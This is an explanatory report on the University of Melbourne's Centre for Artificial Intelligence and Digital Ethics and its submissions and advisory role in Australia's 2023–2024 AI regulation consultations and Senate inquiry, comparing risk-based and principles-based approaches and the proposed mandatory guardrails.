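# CAIDE's submissions to Australian government consultations on AI regulation

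## What is CAIDE, and which government consultations has it joined?

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) is a research centre at the University of Melbourne. Its members include lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and how the law should govern it. Since 2020 they have sent written advice to Australian government bodies on privacy, consumer law, digital platforms and AI.

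In 2023 and 2024, the federal industry department ran two public consultations on regulating AI, and the Senate held an inquiry into AI adoption. CAIDE responded to the first consultation jointly with the university's computing school. CAIDE's head, Jeannie Paterson, sat on the expert group that advised the government on the second. There is no record of a CAIDE submission to the Senate inquiry.

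### The centre and its people

The University of Melbourne established CAIDE in March 2020, according to the centre's *Our Vision*, and announced it in April. The announcement, *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*, named the law school, the engineering school and the faculties of arts and science as partners. CAIDE now lists the law school and the Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology as its founders, and the faculties of Arts, Education, and Medicine, Dentistry and Health Sciences as members.

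Paterson and Tim Miller were the centre's first co-directors. Paterson is a professor at Melbourne Law School who specialises in contracts and consumer law. Miller, from the School of Computing and Information Systems, works on explainable AI, meaning systems that can give people usable reasons for their outputs. Paterson is now the sole director and has two deputies, the philosopher Simon Coghlan and the information systems lecturer Marc Cheong, according to CAIDE's current staff page, *People*. Miller is not on that page, though an older CAIDE page still lists Miller as co-director. CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) dates the deputy posts to 2024 and announces funding for another five years.

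CAIDE has a small core staff of the director, the deputies and a project coordinator. Most of the work comes from academics who hold posts elsewhere in the university and give CAIDE some of their time, and several also belong to other research bodies. Jake Goldenfein and Christine Parker, listed as CAIDE collaborators, are also chief investigators at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a separate national centre. A submission by a University of Melbourne academic is therefore not necessarily a CAIDE submission, and it is safest to attribute one to CAIDE only if CAIDE put its name to it.

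CAIDE, a university centre, writes to government departments partly because its founders made that one of its jobs. The mission statement in its *Annual Report 2020* (2020) includes "government submissions" among the centre's tools, along with research, new subjects and public events. The centre's stated aim is to hold government and business to high ethical standards in their use of AI, but it has no power to make or enforce rules. When CAIDE relaunched in April 2026, Australia's Chief Scientist placed it in the country's system of AI governance "not as a regulator" but as an institution that helps others think clearly (Haymet, 2026). A submission is one of the few formal ways such a body can influence a decision, and it takes little more than the time to write it.

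The University of Melbourne was already making submissions to government consultations before CAIDE existed. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the university's response to a federal paper on AI ethics, researchers from several fields objected to rules written for AI alone. They argued that other digital technologies raise the same privacy and fairness problems, and that an AI-only rule would tempt companies to relabel their products as something else. They also thought that rebuilding the existing legal framework from the ground up was neither desirable nor feasible, and proposed a Technology Commissioner within the Human Rights Commission to oversee that framework. The university wrote this response nine months before CAIDE opened, and at least one contributor, Chris Culnane, later worked on a CAIDE submission.

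### How a consultation works

An Australian government department considering a new policy usually begins by publishing a paper that sets out the problem, sometimes with options, and ends with questions and a deadline. Anyone may reply. A typical example is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation*, an issues paper on automated decisions and AI. It invited comments by 22 April 2022 and stated that the department might use all or part of a submission in government publications. Officials then read the submissions, and the government later publishes a response, but it does not have to adopt the majority view or any other view submitted.

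The 2023 consultation largely followed these steps. On 1 June, the industry department released a discussion paper with 20 questions and a deadline of 26 July, according to *Mind the Gap*, a briefing by the law firm Cornwalls. The department then kept the consultation open until 4 August. In the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, ministers reported hearing from the public, digital rights groups, universities, industry, law firms, health organisations and government agencies. The department published every submission that was not confidential.

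A Senate inquiry is run by parliament, not a government department. The Senate appoints a committee of its members to examine a question. For AI, it used a select committee, which exists only for one inquiry. The committee calls for written submissions, as a department would, but also holds hearings where senators question witnesses in person. It then reports to the Senate with recommendations, which the government can accept, reject or simply note. An organisation can therefore contribute to an inquiry by making a submission or appearing at a hearing. The Australian Government thanked both kinds of contributors in *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its reply to the AI committee, which came more than a year after the committee reported.

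The Senate inquiry was still under way when the industry department opened its second consultation:

- 1 June to 4 August 2023: the industry department consults on "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", the 2023 discussion paper.
- 17 January 2024: the government publishes its interim response, after more than 500 submissions, by the count in Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*.
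- May 2024: the Senate committee is taking evidence; the ADM+S submission bears the date 17 May.
- 5 September to 4 October 2024: the industry department consults on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, the 2024 proposals paper. These dates come from Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*.
- November 2024: the Senate committee reports.
- 2026: the government responds to the Senate committee.

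The second departmental consultation gave people about half as long to reply as the first, on a much more detailed proposal.

### Three ideas about regulation

Much of the disagreement in these consultations was over what kind of law AI needs, and a few terms come up repeatedly.

Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties as the assessed risk rises. For example, an ordinary driver's licence is enough for a small car, but driving a semi-trailer requires further tests. A risk-based AI law would place few requirements on a spam filter and many on a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first. The hard part is deciding in advance which uses count as risky.

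Principles-based regulation sets an outcome and lets the people it regulates decide how to achieve it. For example, Australian consumer law forbids businesses to mislead their customers but does not list every misleading statement, so a shopkeeper has to work out what makes a price tag honest. Such a rule can cover a technology that nobody had thought of when parliament passed it, but a business may not learn exactly what the rule requires until a regulator or a court applies it.

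An ex ante duty is one that a person must meet before any harm occurs. For example, owners of backyard swimming pools in Australia have to fence them whether or not a child ever falls in. Under liability after the event, the owner pays only once someone has come to harm. The 2024 guardrails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources would impose ex ante duties. The department described the guardrails as "preventative measures" that would require the developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take specific steps across the life of a system.

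One law can combine all of these. The 2024 proposal was both ex ante and risk-based, since its guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI. Some replies to the 2023 paper also mixed approaches. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) surveyed those replies and reported that CSIRO, the national science agency, thought approaches based on rights, quality, principles and outcomes could complement a risk-based one. The software company Atlassian suggested a "traffic-light" classification to help set priorities. CAIDE and the computing school asked for an adaptive, flexible approach, which they called principles-based.

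### The earlier submissions

When the 2023 discussion paper came out, CAIDE had been making submissions to federal bodies for three years, mostly about the law surrounding AI: what companies may do with personal data, how platforms treat consumers, and how people prove their identity online. The table draws on CAIDE's 2020 and 2021 annual reports and the list in its *AI, Regulation and Government*.

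| Year | Consultation | Authors | Use, by CAIDE's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI Action Plan | Led by Adam Lodders | No count |
| 2020 | Mapping Australia's AI and autonomous systems capabilities | Led by Gabby Bush | No count |
| 2020–21 | Privacy Act review, Attorney-General's Department | Lodders, with six contributors including Paterson | Discussion paper: 3 quotations, 37 citations. Final report: 1 quotation, 17 citations |
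| 2021 | Digital advertising services inquiry, Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Paterson | No count |
| 2021 | Digital identity legislation, Digital Transformation Agency | Megan Prictor, Mark Taylor and Bush | No count |
| 2022 | Digital platform services inquiry, ACCC | Paterson, Shaanan Cohney, Bush, Liam Harding and Alex Paterson | 2 quotations, 6 citations |
| 2023 | Consumer protection and digital platforms, Treasury | Cohney, Harding and Suelette Dreyfus | No count |

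CAIDE counted one Privacy Act submission in its 2020 report and a "first" one in its 2021 report. These are probably the same document, because Lodders led both and the 2020 entry replied to the review's issues paper. A discussion paper published in October 2021 would cite submissions from that round. CAIDE also counted four submissions in 2021, but one of them answered a United Nations special rapporteur on disability rights, so it should not be counted as advice to Australian governments.

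The Privacy Act submission has the best-documented reception and came closest to AI regulation itself. According to CAIDE (2021), it covered AI and data, automated decision-making, consent, disclosure, enforcement and design. Officials quoted it three times and cited it 37 times in their discussion paper, then quoted it once and cited it 17 times in the final report.

Thirty-seven citations are good evidence that officials read the submission and found it relevant to many of their questions. A quotation is slightly stronger evidence, because somebody chose to keep the submission's wording. But papers like this tend to go topic by topic and cite the submitters who held each view, so a submission that answers many questions will collect many citations, even on points where the department ends up disagreeing. CAIDE did not publish figures for other submitters, so it is unclear whether 37 was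 exceptional or ordinary for a thorough reply.

For the same reason, the drop from 37 to 17 is not evidence of waning interest. One document canvassed options and the other made recommendations, and a second round of submissions had arrived in between. CAIDE reported that it was invited to contribute to that round, but others contributed too. The Allens Hub's *Submission* (2022), from a centre at the University of New South Wales, went in that January. CAIDE lists both sets of figures under a single entry, so it is unclear whether the final report was citing the original submission or a later one. To show influence, one would have to find a recommendation that matched CAIDE's advice and differed from what officials had already been planning, and citation counts cannot identify one.

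### Participation in the three AI processes

CAIDE's *AI and Governance* describes the centre as a regular contributor to government reviews and mentions work with the industry department, Treasury and "many Senate committees", but does not name the committees. CAIDE's general statements about its policy work do not show which of the 2023 and 2024 processes it joined.

HSF Kramer's survey attributes a 2023 submission jointly to CAIDE and the School of Computing and Information Systems. CAIDE's own list of submissions omits it, though it includes the Treasury submission from that year. Because the list is incomplete, the lack of a 2024 entry is weaker evidence that CAIDE made no submission that year. The 2024 annual report records Paterson's appointment to the expert group but no submission on the guardrails, and CAIDE's *Publications*, which offers only a selection of papers, doesn't list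 one either. The official record may also be incomplete. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* reports over 300 submissions, notes that most authors agreed to publication, and warns that technical faults might have kept some from appearing.

Goldenfein and Parker did take part in 2024, but not under CAIDE's name. Both signed a submission on the guardrails, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), and both contributed to the *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024). Neither document counts as a CAIDE submission in the table below.

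| Process | CAIDE submission | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 discussion paper | Documented, jointly with the School of Computing and Information Systems | HSF Kramer's survey of submissions |
| 2024 proposals paper | Unconfirmed | No mention in CAIDE's 2024 report or selected publications; the official record may be incomplete |
| Senate committee, 2024 | Absent from the record | The committee lists no CAIDE submission or witness |

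## What did CAIDE argue in its 2023 submission?

CAIDE and the School of Computing and Information Systems argued that regulation should be flexible and based on principles, that AI made privacy reform more urgent, and that developers should have to look for risks while still designing a system. These three arguments are on record in HSF Kramer's survey of the consultation, which gives each one a sentence. No copy of the submission has been found, though it is probably among the 448 responses that the industry department published.

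HSF Kramer surveyed a sample of submissions, and the firm, then called Herbert Smith Freehills, had also made one itself. Two of the original submissions can be used to check the survey's accuracy. One is *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), from the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches AI safety and ethics. The survey correctly reports the institute's complaint that the government's draft scheme would handle context-specific risks badly, but it omits the institute's case for regulating frontier AI, which was the submission's stated main focus.

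The other original submission is *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023). According to HSF Kramer's survey, ADM+S "agrees" with CAIDE about principles-based regulation. ADM+S actually gave "qualified support" to a risk-based approach, provided that Australia also fixed gaps in its laws and their enforcement, which is compatible with CAIDE's view but different from it. The survey's account of CAIDE is therefore probably right in outline but incomplete, and CAIDE may have written about topics the survey doesn't mention.

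### What the department asked

The industry minister, Ed Husic, released the discussion paper alongside a National Science and Technology Council report on generative AI. Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) lists the two needs that were to guide any new measures: safeguards, especially for high-risk uses, and enough certainty for businesses to invest with confidence.

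The department wanted to find gaps in how Australia governs AI, and it considered standards, tools and business practices as possible remedies along with legislation. According to the Australian Government's description of the paper, the department excluded AI's effects on jobs, national security and intellectual property, as well as purely military uses.

The main choice was between a dedicated AI law and existing general laws, such as privacy, consumer and corporate law. Other questions covered transparency, bans, the government's own use of AI, and whether a risk-based approach was right. The department included a "possible draft" of such an approach to give people something concrete to respond to. Mondaq's *Calculated risk* describes the draft as modelled on the European Union's approach. The table follows the summary in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*,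 a briefing by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons.

| Risk level | Expected impact | Duties | The department's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training | Chess programs, spam filters, chatbots that direct customers to a service |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, additional risk management | Preliminary checks on a business loan applicant's creditworthiness; generative AI that assesses teachers and students |
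| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment that outside experts review, published explanations, additional risk management | Surgical robots, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

An organisation would need someone outside it to check its assessment only at the highest risk level. The draft had no prohibited level, since the department asked about bans separately, and a business could use even high-risk AI once it had met the duties. Some duties would continue after launch. According to the National Law Review, the department envisaged frequent internal monitoring and staff training for tools with a lasting effect on people, such as those used in hiring.

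### CAIDE's three positions

**Principles-based regulation.** CAIDE and the computing school called for an "adaptive and flexible" approach compatible with Australia's current regulatory regime. HSF Kramer reports little else of their reasoning, but compatibility is a substantial reason in itself. Much of the law that already applies to AI sets broad standards, such as the Privacy Act's duty to take reasonable steps to protect personal information, and regulators and courts have experience with such rules. A new AI rule in the same style could sit beside them, whereas a detailed AI code might overlap with or contradict them.

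Other submitters argued for adaptability more fully. The Australian Government reported in its summary of the consultation a concern that rules tied too closely to current AI might not work as intended once the technology changed in unpredicted ways. Some submitters therefore wanted rules that were "technology neutral" or "outcomes focused". CAIDE probably had something similar in mind, judging by its use of the words "adaptive" and "flexible".

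CAIDE's emphasis on existing law is slightly unusual for a university centre. According to the government, industry groups tended to favour strengthening existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. CAIDE seems closer to National Australia Bank, which wanted to harmonise existing laws and add AI-specific rules only where gaps remained. But the survey does not record whether CAIDE opposed a dedicated Act, and an Act can consist of principles.

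CAIDE argued that the risk AI poses to personal privacy made the long-awaited reform of privacy law more urgent. HSF Kramer contrasts this with the bank's suggestion that privacy law could deal with emerging AI risks in its field. If Australia relies on existing law to govern AI, the condition of that law matters a great deal, and the Privacy Act had been under review since 2020.

The department's own ideas on transparency also depended on privacy reform. They built on proposals from the Privacy Act review, under which businesses would disclose when they used personal information in automated decisions and explain those decisions on request, so a delay to privacy reform would also have delayed part of the AI agenda. The Gradient Institute likewise named privacy law as a priority for updating, along with anti-discrimination and consumer law. Support for privacy reform is probably the least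 contested of CAIDE's three positions. It also has the longest history at the centre, whose Privacy Act submission had already covered AI and automated decisions.

CAIDE and ADM+S both stressed that the law should impose ex ante duties on developers, requiring them to identify and reduce risks during design and development, before any harm occurs. The survey doesn't give CAIDE's reasoning, but ADM+S expected such duties to prevent some harms that would otherwise be left to litigation, and to push developers towards better design. Many other submitters also wanted preventive rules, particularly for high-risk uses and for harms that are hard to reverse. For example, compensation paid years later may not restore a business lost because of a faulty automated decision.

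Ex ante regulation can still be based on principles. Regulators often enforce broad standards only after something has gone wrong, but a principle can also apply in advance. For example, a law could require developers to take reasonable steps to find and reduce foreseeable harms before release, without prescribing the tests. Such a duty would go further than the law at the time, which the government itself thought did not adequately prevent AI harms before they occurred. CAIDE was therefore asking for more than reliance on existing law.

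### One loan application under both approaches

The department's loan example shows where the two approaches differ. Suppose a lender buys an AI tool that scores small businesses' credit applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to the lender's staff.

Under the draft scheme, the lender first determines its risk level. The department lists a preliminary creditworthiness check as an example of medium risk, so the lender has to complete a detailed self-assessment, give applicants a plain-language notice and take on additional risk management duties, but it does not need an outside review. The lender can know these requirements before it signs the contract, and a regulator can easily check whether the notice and the assessment exist.

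There is no CAIDE wording to test for the principles-based version, but King & Wood Mallesons proposed something similar in its own response, *KWM submission discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in Australia*. If Australia did need a new AI law across all sectors, the firm wanted it to implement a set of AI Governance Principles, much as the Privacy Act implements the Australian Privacy Principles. A hypothetical example is a principle requiring businesses to take reasonable steps to make automated assessments accurate and fair to the people they affect.

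The lender now has to ask what could go wrong with this particular tool. It might give low scores to businesses with short credit histories, including many owned by recent migrants. Staff might also be too busy to open the low-scoring applications, which would make the "preliminary" score the final decision for those applicants. Reasonable steps would then include testing the scores for bias and having someone read a sample of the rejections. A thorough self-assessment under the draft scheme might find the same problems, but the scheme's duties depend on the level, which stays the same whether or not anyone reads the rejected applications.

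The gap is wider for uses that look harmless. The department rated spam filters low-risk, and most are. But if the lender's filter discards emails from borrowers asking for more time to pay, some of them could default without anyone having seen their request. The draft scheme would require a basic self-assessment and a general explanation. The principle would require the lender to have acted reasonably given what was at stake, and the lender might well have failed to do so. Unlike an AI-only scheme, a principle written for all automated assessments would also cover a lender that scored applicants with an ordinary spreadsheet formula.

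The two approaches would probably have much the same result for surgical robots, because operating on patients with an untested machine would clearly be unreasonable.

Under the principle, the lender has no checklist to follow, so two lenders could buy the same tool, take different precautions and both believe they had complied.

A government can use risk levels to decide how much scrutiny a use of AI gets, and principles to decide what that scrutiny is for. In the loan case, the fairness principle could bind every lender, and lenders whose tools effectively decide the outcome could also have to get an outside review. CSIRO had roughly this mix in mind. HSF Kramer's survey does not report that CAIDE rejected risk levels, so the term "principles-based" does not show that CAIDE opposed them.

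### How the position holds up against other submissions

The Australian Government reported that submitters agreed a risk-based approach was appropriate but had mixed views on how to carry it out. The Gradient Institute's position does not fit that consensus well. It thought AI regulation should begin by examining the risks carefully, but it objected to sorting systems into preset levels with standard controls for each.

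Its first reason was that a single level cannot describe several kinds of risk. A system can be very likely to discriminate unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation. Its second was that each control works against only some risks. A plain-language notice to loan applicants, for instance, does not make a biased score less biased. The Institute expected such a scheme to leave some risks uncontrolled while imposing costly measures that did not help. It also expected some developers to change their products so that they no longer counted as AI, a concern the University of Melbourne had raised in 2019.

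The department had listed sensitivity to context as a benefit of its scheme, since duties would depend on how a business deployed the AI. The draft does distinguish a chatbot that helps shoppers from one that directs people to emergency services, but not between the ways the second chatbot might fail. CAIDE's approach answers this objection fairly well, because a principle about fairness or safety addresses the harm directly and requires the business to choose measures that suit that harm. The Gradient Institute similarly proposed regulation focused on outcomes, mostly through existing sector-specific and general laws, with a new expert body to help regulators apply them.

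ADM+S raised a different problem, that of who decides the risk level. The developer or deployer usually knows the system best but has a reason to call the risk low, because a lower level means less work. ADM+S suggested requiring some organisations to publish their assessments, or setting default levels that would apply unless a business showed that its system was safer.

CAIDE also doubted that three risk levels were enough, and gave an example in which the definitions would understate the risk. If an automated system wrongly cuts off someone's welfare payments, the government can restore the money, so the impact looks brief and reversible, which the definitions treat as low risk. But in the meantime the person may have missed the rent and become homeless.

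CAIDE has no recorded answer to the question of who decides. Even under principles, somebody has to judge what counts as reasonable, and at first that will be the same business with the same incentive. The prospect of a regulator or court disagreeing later is what keeps the business honest, but ADM+S was not confident about that either. It pointed out that some AI harms had no legal remedy in Australia and that the responsible regulators were short of resources, and it argued that any duty to reduce risk needs an "or what?" behind it. Weak enforcement seems a more serious problem for CAIDE's approach than for the draft scheme, because checking whether a lender has sent a notice is easy, while checking whether its credit model is fair takes expertise and time.

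ADM+S and the Gradient Institute were not fully independent critics. Kimberlee Weatherall, the lead author for ADM+S, and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino contributed to both submissions, and the Gradient Institute had seen ADM+S's draft. CAIDE collaborators Jake Goldenfein and Christine Parker also contributed to the ADM+S submission. But ADM+S warned readers not to assume that every contributor endorsed every point, so its arguments cannot be used to infer the missing parts of CAIDE's.

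Businesses made the more practical complaint that broad principles give too little certainty. Submitters who liked the risk-based approach named certainty as one of its benefits, because it matches categories of risk to known obligations, and certainty for investors was one of the department's two aims. Again, no reply from CAIDE is on record. King & Wood Mallesons suggested combining the principles with specific guidance from a regulator. In the loan example, the regulator could publish the tests it expects of credit-scoring tools and revise them as the tools change, which is much easier than amending an Act. The draft scheme was also less certain than it looked. The loan tool is an easy case only because the department used it as an example. A business with an unlisted product would have to decide for itself whether the impact was "difficult to reverse", and submitters disagreed about what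 "high-risk" meant.

The Gradient Institute's point about frontier AI is the hardest for CAIDE's approach to address. The department had asked how regulation should apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, but the Institute thought the draft overlooked the dangers of the most capable ones. It distinguished the risk of using AI for a particular purpose from the risk of developing a model at all. A face recognition system does one task, so it can misidentify people but cannot give them bad medical advice. A frontier model can do many things that its developers never specifically designed, because new abilities appear as they train it with more computing power. The developers cannot predict all of these abilities, and testing may not find the dangerous ones, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon, before the public gets access.

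The Gradient Institute generally preferred to rely on existing law, but it made an exception for frontier AI development because rules for lenders or hospitals do little about a danger that is already in the model when they buy it. It wanted specific regulation requiring developers to show that a model was safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine.

CAIDE's call to mitigate risks during design and development is similar, since it would apply before anyone used the model. But a duty to look for risks is weaker than a duty to demonstrate safety, because a developer could meet it by searching carefully, even if it missed a dangerous ability. Neither duty would be enough if only Australia imposed it. The Gradient Institute pointed out that harms such as cyberattacks and pandemics can cross borders, and it wanted countries to work towards a common approach, possibly with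 binding agreements.

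## What part did CAIDE play in the 2024 guardrails proposal and the Senate inquiry?

CAIDE's clearest link to the guardrails proposal is Jeannie Paterson's seat on the AI Expert Group. CAIDE appears in the Senate committee's list of evidence only as the host of a speech that the head of the corporate regulator gave and later tabled.

### Paterson's seat on the AI Expert Group

Husic announced the AI expert group in February 2024, a month after the government's interim response. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), its twelve members would advise on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. The terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) specified mandatory guardrails, so the group's job was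 mostly to work out what the duties should be, not whether voluntary promises would be enough. The group first met on 2 February and its term ended on 30 June. The government intended to create a permanent advisory body later.

Most of the members were professors. The announcement listed Paterson as founding co-director of CAIDE, but the ADM+S Centre also counted Paterson as an affiliate, so the seat cannot be attributed to CAIDE alone. Three other members came from organisations that had criticised the 2023 draft scheme: Kimberlee Weatherall and Nicolas Suzor of ADM+S, and Bill Simpson-Young, who ran the Gradient Institute. The group also included CSIRO's chief scientist, the chair of the national AI standards committee and an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property.

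A submitter responds to a finished paper, usually in public and by name. An expert group member can influence which options go into the paper, but outsiders cannot easily tell who argued for what. In the proposals paper, the department reports the group's agreement that AI differs from other software in ways that warrant a specific regulatory response. Paterson may have proposed that view or merely accepted it. It is in tension with the University of Melbourne's 2019 objection to AI-only rules, but neither is a CAIDE position.

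The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) describes the group in one place as assisting the department and in another as having "led the development of this proposal". The department's own account suggests that "led" overstates the group's role. The department also drew on earlier consultations, continuing talks with industry, academics and civil society, and work across government, and it published the paper two months after the group's term was due to end.

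### Which AI would count as high-risk

The department's 2023 draft had three risk levels, but the 2024 proposal had a single threshold. The guardrails would apply to high-risk AI, while lower-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, could continue largely unimpeded. A system could count as high-risk because of how people would use it or what the underlying model could do.

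For known or foreseeable uses, the department proposed six principles. The first five cover the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something of similar importance to them
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

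The sixth principle is the severity and extent of those harms. An organisation would consider how many people a system might affect, who they were, how likely the harm was and how well any precautions worked. Counting precautions at this stage is slightly odd, because a business could decide that its safeguards had made a system low-risk and so escape the guardrails that would have required it to keep those safeguards. The organisation would also make the first assessment itself, which was ADM+S's worry about the 2023 draft.

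The department gave some borderline examples from the workplace. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. A rostering system might be high-risk, for instance if it ignored employees' caring duties. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The 2023 paper gave a credit-scoring tool as an example of medium risk. That tool would probably now be high-risk, since the department named access to finance as the kind of interest the third principle protects.

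The European Union and Canada instead list high-risk areas such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The department noted that a list could cover harmless uses in a risky field, and it thought principles would suit new technology better. But it asked whether businesses would need a list to know if the rules applied to them.

The department called its method "principles-based", a term CAIDE had also used in 2023. The department's principles determine which systems the law covers, whereas CAIDE was describing the style of the regulation itself, so the shared term is not evidence that the department had taken CAIDE's advice.

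### General-purpose models

A list of uses does not work well for a general-purpose model, which can do tasks as different as writing code and giving medical advice. The department therefore proposed a second criterion based on capability. It defined a general-purpose model, roughly, as one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. Because nobody can foresee all of those purposes, it proposed applying the guardrails to every such model.

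The department's category of general-purpose models is broader than its reasoning supports. The department introduced the category as covering "advanced, highly-capable" models, but its definition sets no minimum level of capability, so a small and fairly weak model could qualify. The department seems to have recognised the problem, because it asked whether to use a technical threshold instead, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS (a measure of the computation used in training), or to take advice from a scientific panel. It also asked whether some models should face only a subset of the guardrails. The EU places basic duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk", while Canada's draft law applied its guardrails to all general-purpose models.

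Two of the proposed duties were aimed at the most capable models. Developers would have to test general-purpose models adversarially, by deliberately trying to bring out dangerous abilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government. This goes some way towards what the Gradient Institute had wanted in 2023, but the department did not propose a regulator that would have to be satisfied of a model's safety before release.

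### The ten guardrails

| Guardrail | What an organisation would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible, how it trains staff and how it will comply |
| 2. Risk management | Look for risks to people and communities before use, reduce them, and watch for new ones |
| 3. Data and security | Use lawful, representative data, disclose its sources and protect the system from attack |
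| 4. Testing | Test against measurable criteria before release and monitor performance afterwards |
| 5. Human oversight | Enable qualified people to understand the system and step in, or at least to review and reverse its decisions |
| 6. Informing people | Tell people when AI affects a decision about them or when they are dealing with AI; make best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable |
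| 7. Challenge | Run a complaints process and give people enough information to use it |
| 8. Supply chain | Share information about data, limits and risks; report serious failures back to the developer |
| 9. Records | Keep technical documents and hand them to authorities on request |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Demonstrate compliance before release, then again periodically and after major changes |

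The department wanted to give each duty to whoever could best control the risk. In the loan example, the developer has the training data, so it can best test whether the scores disadvantage certain applicants. The lender knows whether its staff ever open the low-scoring applications, so human oversight is largely its responsibility. The lender would also have to tell applicants about the tool, handle their complaints and warn the developer if the scores started to go wrong.

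This division is less clear when the lender modifies the tool. The department's draft definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, so a lender that retrained the tool on its own customers' data might take on the developer's duties as well. The department asked how much a business should be able to change a model before it takes on those duties. It also asked how to treat open-source models, which a business can download and alter without the original developer having any control over the result.

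The strength of conformity assessment, seemingly the strictest guardrail, depends on who does the assessing. The department would have allowed assessment by developers themselves, outside assessors or regulators, and suggested that the choice might depend on how many qualified assessors were available. A certificate that a company awards itself is worth much less to the public than one from an independent assessor. The department was also concerned about record-keeping costs for small businesses, and suggested that they might provide less detailed documents.

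### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department offered three legal options.

**Option 1 would amend existing laws.** Each agency would add any missing guardrails to its own legislation. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and a company operating in only one sector would face little duplication. But agencies might move at different speeds or define high-risk AI differently, and some might not make the changes a priority. Many existing laws also apply to the business using AI but not to the company that built it. A credit law, for example, might cover a lender but not its software supplier.

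**Option 2 was a framework law.** Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single Act, but the duties would have no force until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the duties with their existing penalties. This would fix the inconsistent definitions, but a developer not covered by existing law could remain uncovered.

**Option 3** was to pass a standalone AI Act that would impose the guardrails directly, including on developers. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with more powers, would enforce them. As in Canada's draft law, the Act could exempt sectors with equivalent rules, such as medical devices. The department warned of overlapping duties, poor coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to set up the regulator.

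The department did not announce a preference, but its analysis favours option 3. The department considers the gaps in the first two options inherent, but expects "good legislative design" to deal with most of the third option's problems. That may be too optimistic, because many agencies would have to agree on which sectors to exempt, and the department expected option 2 to be slow partly because it required the same kind of agreement.

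It is hard to guess which option CAIDE would have chosen. It wanted compatibility with existing regulation in 2023, which suggests one of the first two, but it also called for duties on developers, which would fit the third better.

### The missing submission

The department had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024, according to Ornelas and colleagues. None is known to be from CAIDE or the University of Melbourne, so this report has no CAIDE answers on the definition, the guardrails or the legal options.

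Paterson's seat on the Expert Group does not explain this by itself. Ed Santow was also a member, and the Human Technology Institute, which he co-founded at the University of Technology Sydney, still lodged its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) on the closing day. ADM+S researchers also made a submission. None of its thirteen authors had been on the Expert Group, so a centre could evidently respond while its Expert Group members stayed out of it.

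CAIDE may have been busy with other policy work. It says it held five AI policy forums between August and November 2024, on copyright, legal education, competition, political deepfakes and fraud. These were private roundtables under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and a policy paper followed each one. The September forum, held the month the guardrails consultation opened, was about competition.

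The submission closest to a Melbourne view is by Angus and colleagues, including CAIDE collaborators Jake Goldenfein and Christine Parker, who signed as ADM+S researchers. They favour an AI Act, with possible exemptions for heavily regulated sectors and stricter, immediate duties for government. Disallowable instruments would set out the details, including what counts as high-risk. These are binding rules made under an Act. Parliament can strike them down but does not have to pass them as new legislation. A central AI body, not necessarily a permanent one, would keep the rules current. This is a good answer to the objection that an AI Act would soon be out of date, but it would leave many important decisions to whoever wrote the instruments.

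### CAIDE in the Senate committee's records

The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists 245 submissions to the Senate committee. Neither CAIDE nor the University of Melbourne is among the named submitters or the listed witnesses. Nine entries have the name withheld and one is confidential, so a CAIDE submission can't be ruled out completely, but a university centre would have little reason to hide its name. The Victorian universities Monash, La Trobe, Deakin, RMIT and Swinburne each appear in some form, as do ADM+S and the Gradient Institute.

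Associate Professor Alysia Blackham made Submission 75. The committee lists no affiliation for Blackham, although it does for many other academics, so this was a personal submission, not a university's or centre's.

People from CAIDE spoke to other parliamentary inquiries that year. Marc Cheong, for example, gave evidence to a House of Representatives committee on the digital transformation of workplaces, but according to CAIDE, he appeared as part of a different University of Melbourne research initiative.

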